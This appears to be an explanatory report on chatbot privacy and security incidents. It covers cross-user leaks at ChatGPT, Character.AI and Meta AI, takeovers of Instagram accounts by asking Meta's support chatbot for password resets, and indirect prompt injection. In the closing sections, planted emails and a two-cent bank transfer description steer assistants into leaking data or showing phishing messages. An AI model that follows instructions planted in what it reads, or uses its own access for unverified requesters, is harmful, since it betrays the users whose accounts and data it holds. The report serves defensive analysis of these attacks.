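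The Kazakh company report could similarly mix a remembered name and layout with invented figures, although nobody has traced it to a source. Barbero and colleagues caution that their method relies on control over the formatting, which users of closed models don't normally have.

Some unprompted output contains working personal details. Kwon and Zou found links to Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts in passages where a model got stuck repeating itself. They estimated that such links or email addresses appeared in 0.78% of cases for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were dead or invented, but one Llama sample contained Facebook and Instagram links that worked when the researchers checked them in January 2026. A real person's details in an unexplained reply therefore don't prove that the chatbot leaked another user's conversation.

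Old conversations with chatbots can also be training data. In Kwon and Zou's study, a DeepSeek model produced a mathematics question labelled as from a human and a solution labelled as from GPT. The labels matched the format of ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised this exchange or invented it. Gizmodo reported in March 2023 that OpenAI could still use ordinary customers' chats for training, although the company said it removed identifying information and had promised not to use data from companies paying for the API.

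So in principle, an empty prompt could return something another user had once typed, even if the service never mixed up two sessions. The privacy harm might be the same, but the repair would be different. A programmer can fix a session bug in the surrounding software, but memorised text is part of the model, so keeping it out of responses may require retraining the model or filtering its output.

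### Does the 2025 explanation settle the 2023 report?

OpenAI investigated the audio bug and explained why the model had received an empty query. It published no comparable investigation of the 2023 report, which involved a different product and an older model. But tanepiper already knew the prompts were empty, so the only open question was whether an empty prompt could produce such replies without a leak. OpenAI's statement that its text models behave this way, and the experiments on open models, show that it could.

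Entries in the bot's archive support the same conclusion. On 25 May 2023, four consecutive hourly prompts produced a greeting, a question about whether someone called John was a doctor, a list of ways AI could help a president make policy, and the reply about chest pain. The second and third replies included the question as well as the answer. A reply meant for another user would normally have contained only the answer, because the question would have been in that user's own message. Chatbots sometimes repeat a question before answering it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

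The archive also gives the total number of tokens for each exchange. The total for the reply about John is 47, and by a rough count the visible text accounts for about 40 of those. The tags around an empty message would need about as many tokens as remain, so the total is too small to include a stranger's earlier conversation. But a faulty service might have returned the wrong reply and counted only the tokens in tanepiper's own request, so the totals don't rule out a leak either.

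By November 2023, a newer version of GPT-4 was replying that the bot seemed to have sent an empty message by accident. Either better training or a repair to the service would explain the change. The bot had been posting the replies publicly, but neither version of tanepiper's post mentions a user who recognised one as coming from their own conversation. That counts slightly against a leak, though few people would recognise a general list of reasons for chest pain.

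A leak is unlikely, because tanepiper's post contains no private detail traceable to a real user, and invention, perhaps mixed with memorised text, explains all the replies it quotes. The main reason for caution is that reviewers can be too quick to blame hallucination. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) reports that in 2026 Bugcrowd reopened a different report of a cross-user leak in ChatGPT and accepted it as genuine, with a $2,000 reward. tanepiper's report stays at "suspected" because OpenAI has not published the server logs that could rule out a leak.

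## Which leaks between chatbot users have been confirmed?

A leak from the month before tanepiper's post is much better documented, because OpenAI published a detailed account of it. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to a stranger if both users were active around the same time.

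OpenAI then found that the same bug might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that Monday. Another user could have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number, but not the full number.

The service had sent some subscription confirmation emails to the wrong people, and the page for managing a subscription could show another user's details. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open one of those emails or visit that page during the nine hours. OpenAI had not confirmed any earlier cases but could not rule them out.

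### The fault behind the March 2023 leak

ChatGPT's servers keep copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that they don't have to query the main database for every request. They reach the cache through redis-py, a free library that many other companies also use. The library keeps a pool of open connections. For each request to the cache, a server takes a connection from the pool, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection. Replies arrive in the order the queries were sent, and the library relied on that order to match them up.

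Suppose Ana opens her subscription page and her request is cancelled after it is sent but before the answer arrives. The connection returns to the pool with her answer still unread. Ben then opens his own subscription page, and his request uses the same connection and receives the first answer in the queue, which is Ana's. Such mix-ups usually caused an error because the leftover answer was the wrong type of data, but Ben requested the same type as Ana, so the server shows him her details. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made these mix-ups much more likely.

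The language model was not involved in this leak. Because the fault was in a shared library, it received a CVE, which flaws in hosted chatbots often lack. NVD's *CVE-2023-28858*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that it was prompted by reports about ChatGPT. The library's first fix addressed commands sent in batches. A second entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-28859*, covers later versions that addressed the leakage more generally. OpenAI also added its own check that cached data belongs to the person requesting it.

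Two regulators counted the users affected by the leak in their countries. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission counted 687 and traced the exposure to the same bug and the same nine hours, as Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports. The commission fined OpenAI about $3,000 for failing to report the breach properly, but found insufficient grounds to conclude that the company had neglected its safeguards. Italy's regulator counted 440, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). Neither count shows how many users had their details seen by a stranger. The Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's order in March 2026, but it ruled only on jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), so the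 ruling does not affect the Italian count.

### The strangers' chats of January 2024

On 29 January 2024, Chase Whiteside, a ChatGPT user in Brooklyn, asked the chatbot for names for the colours in a palette. When he returned to the site moments later, his history contained several conversations he had never had. He sent seven screenshots to Ars Technica. Two showed usernames and passwords, apparently for a support system used by pharmacy staff. Other conversations concerned a presentation, an unpublished research proposal and a computer program. Ars Technica first reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations.

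Hallucination was a poor explanation because ordinary software, not the model, builds the list of past conversations from stored records. Somebody had very probably typed those messages into ChatGPT, but it was unclear how they had ended up in Whiteside's account.

OpenAI concluded that someone had stolen the user's login. *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that, according to a company representative, the conversations were created from Sri Lanka at about the same time as logins from there. The pattern matched the activity of groups that pool other people's accounts to give away free access to ChatGPT. Everyone who uses such an account leaves conversations in its history, where the owner can read them. OpenAI told BGR that this was "not a case of ChatGPT showing another users' history".

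Whiteside doubted OpenAI's explanation that his account had been stolen. His password had nine mixed characters, and he said he used it for only one other account, with Microsoft. He couldn't check for himself because ChatGPT didn't show users their recent logins at the time. It also didn't offer two-factor authentication. OpenAI's explanation depends on records that nobody outside the company has examined, but it is specific and accounts for why the chats seemed to come from several unrelated people. A mix-up between accounts would not explain the Sri Lankan logins. This was most likely a stolen account rather than a cross-user leak, although the pharmacy passwords may well have been real.

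Public lists of AI incidents classify the case differently. *ChatGPT Data Leak Exposes User Conversations and Credentials*, an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still has the original interpretation in its title, though its AI-generated summary includes OpenAI's explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 657* lists the case as an alleged account compromise. The number of leaks counted from such headlines will therefore depend on the list used.

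### Character.AI and Meta AI

In December 2024, many users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, reported that it had logged them into a stranger's account, where they could see the stranger's chats and identifying information (Tangermann, *Character.AI Appears to Have Accidentally Let Users See Each Others’ Chat Histories*). The company confirmed that there had been a problem. *Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident* (Kim, 2024) summarises a later company blog post, which said the exposure had lasted about ten minutes and affected less than 0.01% of users. An update to the list of featured characters on the homepage caused the exposure. For most people whose chats were exposed, only the first page of one conversation was visible.

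One detail in the users' reports supports this, though it sounds milder than being logged into someone else's account. Some users reportedly tried to delete the stranger's account and deleted their own instead. If so, the site was showing them another person's pages while they were still logged into their own accounts.

A flaw in Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, could have let someone deliberately collect strangers' data, whereas the ChatGPT and Character.AI leaks required no attack. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, reported the flaw to Meta on 26 December 2024 and received $10,000. Meta's servers gave each prompt and its result an identification number but did not check whether the person requesting an item was allowed to see it. The numbers were easy to guess, according to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated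 content* (2025).

Meta told TechCrunch that it had fixed the bug in January 2025. *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) describes the January fix as temporary and dates the full fix to 24 April. It also quotes Meta as saying that prompts and AI-generated media were at risk. That description is narrower than Malwarebytes' headline, *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025).

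Meta said it had found no evidence of abuse, but this is hard to assess because Meta has not published how far back its records went or whether misuse would have been noticeable in them. The case belongs under "demonstrated". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1172* (2025) lists Meta's users among those allegedly harmed, and its automatic classification gives AI as the cause, although no victim is known and the missing check was in conventional server code.

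OpenAI fixed another web flaw on 26 October 2026, eight days after the security firm Parameter Labs reported it. Someone who created a malicious shared chat could have stolen the private conversations of any logged-in user who opened it, because the page ran code that ChatGPT had failed to screen. OpenAI rated the flaw critical and paid $5,000. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that the researchers tested it only on their own accounts, so this case also counts as "demonstrated".

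Many other chats that seemed private have become public through share links, without any leak between accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025) describes more than 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots that users had shared by link and that search engines or web archives had reportedly collected. In July 2026, *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* (Cox, 2026) reported the same problem with Claude. The share button warned that anyone with the link could read the chat but did not mention search engines, according to InternetUA's *Скандал із приватністю. Як приватні бесіди з Claude потрапили в пошуковики* (2026). This kind of exposure can harm people as much as a leak between accounts, but the remedy is a clearer warning or a block on search engines, not better separation of accounts.

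### The disputed ChatGPT case of 2026

Adam Uzonyi, a security researcher, reported that ChatGPT had given him another person's private information while he was using it normally. Unlike the earlier leaks, this one appeared in the model's reply. He labelled one of his reports "prompt injection" but later wrote that he had not used that technique.

A reviewer closed Uzonyi's report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. His follow-up was marked as a duplicate, so he filed a third report, marked urgent. The original was then reopened with a message saying that a broader internal review had confirmed the issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, and the report received the top severity rating and a $2,000 payment. Bugcrowd published the case in August 2026.

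*Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) contradicts itself on whether OpenAI confirmed a leak between users. The abstract states that OpenAI later confirmed the data was authentic and belonged to an unrelated user. Further down, the paper states that OpenAI "did not confirm the observed content was authentic information belonging to another user". OpenAI acknowledged only that the output appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation. The document seems to be a partly corrected draft, since it still contains a notice forbidding its publication. The narrower statement is safer to rely on because it weakens the author's own case.

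OpenAI's repair doesn't prove that the output contained another user's data, because the 2025 audio bug was also a real fault that OpenAI agreed to fix, and the text it produced was invented. The top severity rating suggests a real leak, since a bug that only made the model ramble would hardly deserve it. A real leak is therefore more likely than not, but the case remains "suspected" because the model may have invented the data.

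Uzonyi suggests two ways it could have happened. Model servers save some intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice, and a mix-up there could make the model answer as if someone else's messages were part of the conversation. Alternatively, the software that searches uploaded files may have included other users' files in a search. He ran no tests to distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI has not published the cause.

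A laboratory experiment shows that the first kind of fault would produce convincing leaks. In *Here is a GIFT* (2026), researchers used a known security hole to tamper with vLLM, a program for running language models, so that it reused the first user's saved calculations for everyone. A second user then received the same reply as the first, including a greeting to "Alice". Because the researchers caused the fault deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such leaks happen by accident.

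### Telling a leak from an invention

Where the stray text appeared is a good first clue to whether it came from another user. Software fills in a history list or a billing page from stored records, so a stranger's data there is unlikely to be invented. Text in a model's reply needs further checks because the model may have made it up.

| Case | Where the data appeared, or could have | Grade as a cross-user leak |
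|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Chat history, billing page and emails | Harm confirmed by the operator |
| ChatGPT, January 2024 | Chat history | Probably not a leak, but a stolen account |
| Character.AI, December 2024 | Account pages | Harm confirmed by the operator |
| Meta AI, reported December 2024 | Response from Meta's server | Demonstrated |
| ChatGPT shared chats, October 2026 | Sent to the attacker from the victim's browser | Demonstrated |
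| Uzonyi's report, 2026 | The model's reply | Suspected |

When a chatbot's reply contains text that seems to come from another user, the best way to check for a leak is to examine the operator's logs. With the right records, the operator can see what was in the context window and search other accounts for the same text. If another user's file was in the window, there was a leak; otherwise, the model probably invented the text or had memorised it. But even an operator may not have the records it needs. OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the people affected by a bug in March 2023, but it also had to improve its logging to be sure that the bug had stopped.

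Outsiders can seldom make this check because they see the reply but not everything the model read. The records that would settle the matter contain other customers' conversations, so a company can't show them to everyone who complains without creating a second leak. The company therefore has to make the check itself, despite its obvious interest in the result. Regulators can demand more than a customer can, but they too depend on the company's cooperation. When South Korea's regulator asked OpenAI how it collected and processed data, many of the answers were too general for a thorough assessment, according to Asia IP.

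Uzonyi proposes that bug bounty programmes send every report of someone else's personal data to a reviewer with access to the logs before anyone can close it. This is sensible because repeating the prompt cannot replace a search of the records. He also thinks that specific, consistent details should prompt such a search. They do justify one, though on their own they are weak evidence of a leak.

An outsider without the logs can look for a true fact that the model could not have produced without a leak. The Kazakh company's figures failed this test. The working social-media links in Kwon and Zou's study would also fail it, because they could have come from training data. A private fact would be much better evidence, but often only the person concerned can confirm it. A researcher also cannot properly test a leaked password by logging in, because that would be a break-in.

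A real leak between accounts may never recur, so failing to reproduce it is weak evidence against it if it depends on timing. The March 2023 bug, for example, required a cancelled request and then a matching request on the same connection, which no user could have arranged on demand. Repetition doesn't confirm a leak either, because a model can produce the same memorised passage many times without leaking anything from another account.

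A better version of the test uses two accounts that both belong to the researcher, who puts a marker in one and looks for it in the other. The marker is long and random, so a model has practically no chance of guessing it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) did this with two separately logged-in clients sharing one model server. The second client loaded the first one's saved session in all 200 trials, but the model repeated the secret in only 63% of them, so checking only the replies would have missed more than a third of these failures.

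Markers work only for faults that a researcher can trigger. For a brief accident, the best outside evidence may be several witnesses who saw the same thing. Several Character.AI users reported finding themselves in the same stranger's account, and separate hallucinations would be unlikely to involve the same person. Tanepiper, Badugu and Uzonyi each had only the chatbot replies they received as evidence.

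## How were Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's support chatbot?

In the spring of 2026, people took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to send a password reset to their own email address. Meta's system should have rejected the address because it had no connection with the account. Nobody disputes the central facts, whereas in the suspected ChatGPT leaks the question was whether a chatbot's reply contained real data. The attackers showed off the accounts they had taken, and within a week Meta described the fault in letters to state attorneys general.

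### Why a chatbot had power over account recovery

Meta's users had complained for years that they could not get help after a hack. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed against Meta that September, alleged that the company had gutted its customer support team in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. It also cited a letter dated 6 March 2024, in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in one year. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Meta later conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations".

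That concession appears in Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), a December post announcing tests of an AI support assistant on Facebook. The assistant was meant to help people recover accounts, change settings and manage their profiles. Meta also reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year across the two services. It partly credited AI, and said its systems were better than ever at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations.

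On 19 March 2026 Meta began offering the assistant worldwide. In the launch post, Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and answer most requests in under five seconds. Meta said it could reset passwords on Facebook and would do so on Instagram "in the future". Meta also said the assistant had started helping people who could not log in to either service, in select cases in the US and Canada. The attackers probably used this login help, because Meta later described the tool involved as one for people locked out of Instagram.

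In the launch post, Meta also said that one of its newer AI systems had stopped an account takeover after noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, which might each have looked harmless to a human reviewer. Many of the Instagram takeovers must have looked similar, and Meta has not explained why its systems missed them. The attackers may have avoided one of these warning signs, since KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that they disguised their location.

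### How the takeovers became public

Over the last weekend of May, hackers put pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. On Sunday 31 May, instructions for misusing the assistant spread through several Telegram channels. Pro-Iranian hackers released a video that they said showed the method working.

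The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, came the next day and added the cosmetics retailer Sephora to the list of hijacked accounts. Some users who had lost their accounts complained that they couldn't take the problem to a human.

A hacker's video is weak evidence by itself, but reporters could check part of this one. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, TechCrunch looked at the public inbox shown in the video and verified that the code had arrived there. A message in an inbox that reporters can open is much harder to fake than a picture of a chat.

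The dormant Obama White House account is the best-known case and one of the least certain. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it was done through the assistant. Both sides had something to gain from their version, since the hackers were advertising their method and Meta would have liked to keep a former president's name out of the story. Neither has published evidence that would settle the matter.

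Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, also lost access to her account. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, she wrote that someone had changed her password without her knowledge after repeated attempts to reset it. At the time, she could not tell whether she was being hacked or Meta's account settings were malfunctioning. Her experience is consistent with the chatbot method, but also with other kinds of attack.

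Besides politics, the hackers had a financial motive. Instagram's earliest users claimed many of the shortest and plainest usernames, and collectors pay thousands of dollars for them on underground markets. The Telegram channels that shared the method also carried ads for apparently stolen names, including common forenames and the names of countries. The hackers claimed that the names they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars, but nobody has checked that figure. Asking a chatbot took almost no money or effort, whereas thieves had previously needed to phish the owner, break into the owner's email, or bribe someone at a phone company to move the owner's number to another SIM card.

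### How many people, and for how long?

Meta reported to the Office of the Maine Attorney General that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine. This total is better read as a maximum, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, reported on 6 June that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta called its figure of 37 Nebraskans an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have made some of the resets. Meta presumably counted the total the same way.

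Meta also had not formally notified all these people by 6 June. It had sent security warnings and password resets to many users that week, but according to the Nebraska letter, it still intended to send the formal notices. The Maine entry dates those notices to 19 June.

According to the letter, Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication on, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. The total therefore excludes users with two-factor authentication whose passwords the attackers changed. So at most 20,225 accounts were taken over, but more people may have received an unwanted reset.

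The state figures suggest that many victims lived outside the United States. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, so if all 20,225 victims had been Americans spread evenly across the country, the two states would have had around 200 of them, but they had 67. This comparison is rough, since the attackers probably chose at least some accounts for their names and had no reason to pick evenly across states.

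The Maine entry dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. If every case in the count was a real takeover, the attackers took over about 460 accounts a day on average, though the rate probably rose as word spread. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* found the duration more notable than the number of accounts. The abuse began less than a month after the assistant's worldwide launch.

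Some reports put the start earlier. Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to 404 Media's reporting as relayed in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take*. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram*, drew on the same messages and wrote that the flaw had existed for "several months". The March date is compatible with Meta's, since people could have discussed the flaw, or tried it a few times, before the first takeover Meta could identify in its records. "Several months" is harder to accept because, counted back from 1 June, it would predate the March launch, when Meta was still publicly testing the assistant only on Facebook. The faulty code could be older than the assistant, but Meta has not published its history. Six weeks is the best-supported figure for the takeovers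 themselves.

The end date is also slightly uncertain. Meta's letter dates the tool's shutdown to 31 May, and on Monday 1 June the company's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the problem "has already been fixed". But on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of Tuesday's victims may have lost their accounts earlier and only just noticed. Others may have been locked out by the new security check that Meta was imposing on affected accounts. People selling stolen names also had a reason to claim that they could get more. A second way in remains possible, but no report documents one.

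### The check that failed

Account recovery is hard to secure because the person asking cannot log in. In the example of the late parcel, the shop's server could already identify the customer's account. A locked-out user can only claim to own an account, so the service needs other evidence. Usually it sends a link to an email address that the owner registered earlier, and whoever opens the link is probably the owner.

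Opening a password reset link is evidence that someone owns the account only if the link went to an address already on file. If Dana registered with her work email, the person who opens a link sent there is probably Dana. But if a stranger supplies a new address and the link goes there, opening it shows only that he has access to that address.

According to Meta's letter, its system made this mistake and sent links to addresses that were not on file.

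Press descriptions of the hackers' material differ slightly from Meta's letter. In them, the assistant added the new address to the account, sent a one-time code there, and offered a password reset once it received the code. Meta mentions neither a code nor a change of registered address in its letter, though it may well be describing the same process and leaving out a step. The difference affects what Meta would need to fix. If the assistant could add an address to an account, checking the address before each reset would not be enough, because the attacker's address would already be on file. Meta would also have to control who could add an address.

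### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had protected anyone. Quartz (2026) wrote that the flaw let attackers bypass it, and The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post, made the same claim in its headline. Tangermann wrote that changing the email address had let the hackers complete the two-factor step. But KrebsOnSecurity reported that the hackers behind the video had said their method failed against every account with two-factor authentication switched on.

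Engadget's account resolves most of the conflict. The attackers could request a password reset for an account with two-factor authentication, but they could not then take the account over. Meta likewise wrote in its letter that a new password was enough to log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. The hackers had reason to exaggerate what their method could do and Meta had reason to play it down, so their agreement on this point is fairly strong evidence.

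The confusion probably came from the one-time code in the video, which went to the attacker's own inbox as part of the reset but looked like a second factor. A two-factor code goes to the owner's phone or authenticator app, and the assistant did not hand that over. KrebsOnSecurity thought even a code sent by text message, the weakest form of two-factor authentication Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the takeovers.

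### Did the tool "function as intended"?

Meta's explanation of the fault, that the tool "functioned as intended" and only a separate code path failed, is plausible. The assistant was meant to take a request and pass it on, and other code was meant to check the address. David C recommends dividing the work in much the same way. If the check had worked, the wording of the attackers' requests would not have mattered.

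But the code that failed does not seem to have been very separate from the tool. Meta's letter says that disabling the assistant removed the vulnerable code path from production, which suggests that attackers reached the bug through the assistant. The letter also defines the tool as a system that helps locked-out users regain access, and such a system is not working properly if it gives accounts to strangers, even if the part that holds the conversation works.

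Critics objected to the design as well as the bug. Willison (2026), who had trouble believing the story until he saw it verified from several sources, advised against connecting a support bot in a way that allows "one-shot account takeovers". That advice would hold even if the address check had been sound, because any single check can fail. A delay, or a warning to the old address before a new one could be used, would have given the owner a chance to object.

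Human support staff can also be tricked or bribed. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to KrebsOnSecurity that callers talk them into giving up accounts, and the older trade in stolen usernames relied partly on bribed phone company employees. The Next Web therefore gave human agents too much credit when it argued that one would have verified the requester's identity as a matter of course. A human team is more likely to have an advantage in noticing repeated requests. Staff who handled hundreds of requests a day to send resets to unfamiliar addresses might well have mentioned it to one another, whereas an automated service can process the same requests for weeks without anyone noticing, unless somebody has set up an alert for the pattern.

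Some commentators looked for the cause in Meta's management. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, quoted by Computing, blamed engineers who were "going overboard to use AI for everything" and had no incentive to work on security. He also said Instagram had moved some of its trust and safety staff to AI projects. He may be right, but nobody outside Meta has shown how the bug got into the code or who should have caught it. Whittaker noted Meta's recent layoffs but wrote that the circumstances were not yet clear.

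### Was it prompt injection?

Willison seems right to doubt that the attack was prompt injection, as The CyberSec Guru called it. Meta intended people to ask the assistant to email them a reset link. The attackers made the same request for other people's accounts, and nothing in the published descriptions shows them overriding the assistant's instructions or disguising what they wanted.

If Meta's system prompt left the address check to other code, even a model immune to prompt injection would have passed on the stranger's address, and the takeovers would still have happened. Meta has not published the system prompt, so it is possible that the prompt instructed the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses and that the attackers got the model to ignore that instruction. In that case the attack would count as direct prompt injection, and Meta's statement that the tool functioned as intended would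 be wrong. The published evidence favours the simpler explanation that the prompt left the check to other code.

The term "confused deputy" fits better. The recovery system had authority to reset the password of any Instagram account, because anyone might get locked out, and a stranger without that authority used the system's by asking. Meta's system had a harder version of the problem than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's customers were logged in, whereas the assistant served people whose identity was in question.

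A company that treats the case as prompt injection may train the model to reject suspicious requests or add warnings to the system prompt. Neither would have fixed the flaw, which was that the system didn't compare two email addresses. A few lines of ordinary code can do that reliably.

### What Meta did about it

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty path. It then required a security check for the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords through verified channels. The company promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and it began reviewing similar recovery systems across its services.

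So when Stone said on 1 June that the problem was fixed, Meta had switched the tool off. In its letter four days later, Meta still described repairing the check as work to be done. For users, the shutdown had the same effect as a repair, since nobody could reach the bug while the tool was off.

Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen. The intruders could have read private messages, contact details, dates of birth and activity history, and reached linked accounts. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) lists these as exposed data, a stronger claim than Meta's "potentially accessible". Whittaker asked the company to clarify but had received no answer when he published. Meta did not offer victims identity theft protection, according to the Maine entry.

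Meta sent its letters because the law required it to report breaches. Neither Whittaker nor Muncaster mentions a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit over the takeovers. The 2024 class action concerns users who lost their accounts before the assistant existed.

### How far the pattern extends

Goldin expected many more attacks on chatbots that handle account recovery. Research presented in 2026 at DEF CON 34, a large hacker convention, gives some idea of how many companies might be vulnerable. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing AI customer-service agents without automated scanning tools and earned more than $50,000 in bounties. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that he got agents to disclose secrets and take unauthorised actions in a victim's name.

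In many of his findings, as in the Meta case, the agent or the software around it accepted weak evidence of who was asking and then used its own access to that person's account. The faults were much more varied than in the Meta case, where a single check was missing, and some lay in email or telephone systems much older than chatbots. Connecting an agent to these systems made their old weaknesses more useful to attackers, because a forged identity could now trigger an action without an employee reading the request.

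The bounties show that companies took at least some of the reports seriously, but not how common the flaws are. The write-up doesn't say how many agents De Ceukelaire tested, and $50,000 could represent a few serious flaws or many small ones. Intigriti also makes money from bug bounties, so it benefits when companies worry about such flaws. The findings count as "demonstrated" because De Ceukelaire was looking for flaws to report.

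Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also argue that having a human in the process doesn't make an agent safe. An employee who approves an agent's draft can judge only what appears on the screen, and an attacker may be able to influence that too. Having a person approve each reset might therefore not have prevented the takeovers at Meta, because the reviewer would also have needed to see that the address was new to the account.

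The same fault occurs in chatbots that only a company's staff can use. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Beede at the same convention, describes a month of authorised attacks on two assistants in Slack, a workplace messaging service. One assistant helped with IT and security, and the other with software development. Both were in everyday use and connected to internal systems. They carried out requests through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program instead of a person, and these accounts had more access than they needed. An employee could therefore use an assistant's permissions to get things that the employee's own login would not have allowed.

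## Can an email or a web page turn an assistant against its own user?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, a document or a web page that the victim's assistant reads. The assistant may then follow them using the victim's permissions, which can cover an inbox, a company's shared files or a list of bank payments. The people who took over Instagram accounts instead typed their requests directly into Meta's chat.

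Researchers have shown that this can happen in widely used products. Between January 2025 and September 2026, they demonstrated it, or something close to it, once on Microsoft 365 Copilot, once on the assistant of the Dutch bank bunq, and five times on ChatGPT. All seven were proofs of concept with no known victims.

### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three features that are dangerous in combination: the assistant can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could leak the data.

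Suppose Maria's assistant can open web pages and read her work email, which includes a message about staff salaries. A stranger emails her an instruction to find the salaries and send them to a website he runs. The next morning, Maria asks for a summary of her new mail. The software puts the stranger's email into the context window with the rest. The model has no reliable way to tell Maria's wishes from his, so it may send him the salaries as well as giving her the summary.

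Removing any one of the three features would stop this theft. If the assistant skipped mail from outside the company, the stranger's instruction would never reach the model. If it could read only outside mail, the model might follow the instruction but would find no salaries. If it could not contact a website or send a message, the figures might appear in Maria's summary, but only she would read them. These restrictions work even if the model doesn't recognise the trick. That matters because a designer can list what an assistant has access to, but not every sentence that might mislead it.

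People want assistants with all three features. An email inbox supplies two of them, because its contents are private and anyone can write to it. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read problem reports that anyone could file, open private code, and publish changes. Users can create the same combination by connecting tools from several suppliers, none of whom sees the whole setup.

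The way out is the hardest of the three to eliminate, because almost any outside contact can provide one. Even a link in the assistant's answer may be enough if the user clicks it. Willison listed 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which this kind of attack worked on a real product, including products from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the way out. That is a sensible emergency repair, but the model is still as easy to mislead as before, so the next way out anyone finds will work just as well.

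Willison's analysis covers only data theft. An assistant that can't send data out can still give its user false information, or delete something if it has a tool for that.

### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

The bunq case shows how a stranger's words can reach a reader with someone else's authority. The bank has more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an assistant that answers questions about their money. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security company Blue41 that began with a transfer of €0.02.

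Anyone who sends money can attach a short description, such as "rent for May". The description is fairly safe while the app only displays it, because a customer who sees an odd message beside a two-cent payment can tell that the sender wrote it.

When the customer asked about recent transactions, the software fetched the records and placed them in the assistant's context window. The bank had good reason to trust the amounts and dates, which its own systems had produced, but the model received them together with a transaction description that a stranger had written.

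In Blue41's demonstration, the description led the assistant to show the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. The customer would have had good reason to believe it. Banks often tell people to ignore suspicious emails and open the app instead, and this message appeared in the app, in answer to a question the customer had just asked. It could also mention real payments, which a stranger's email usually can't. The bank's software passed along the stranger's text without the stranger's name.

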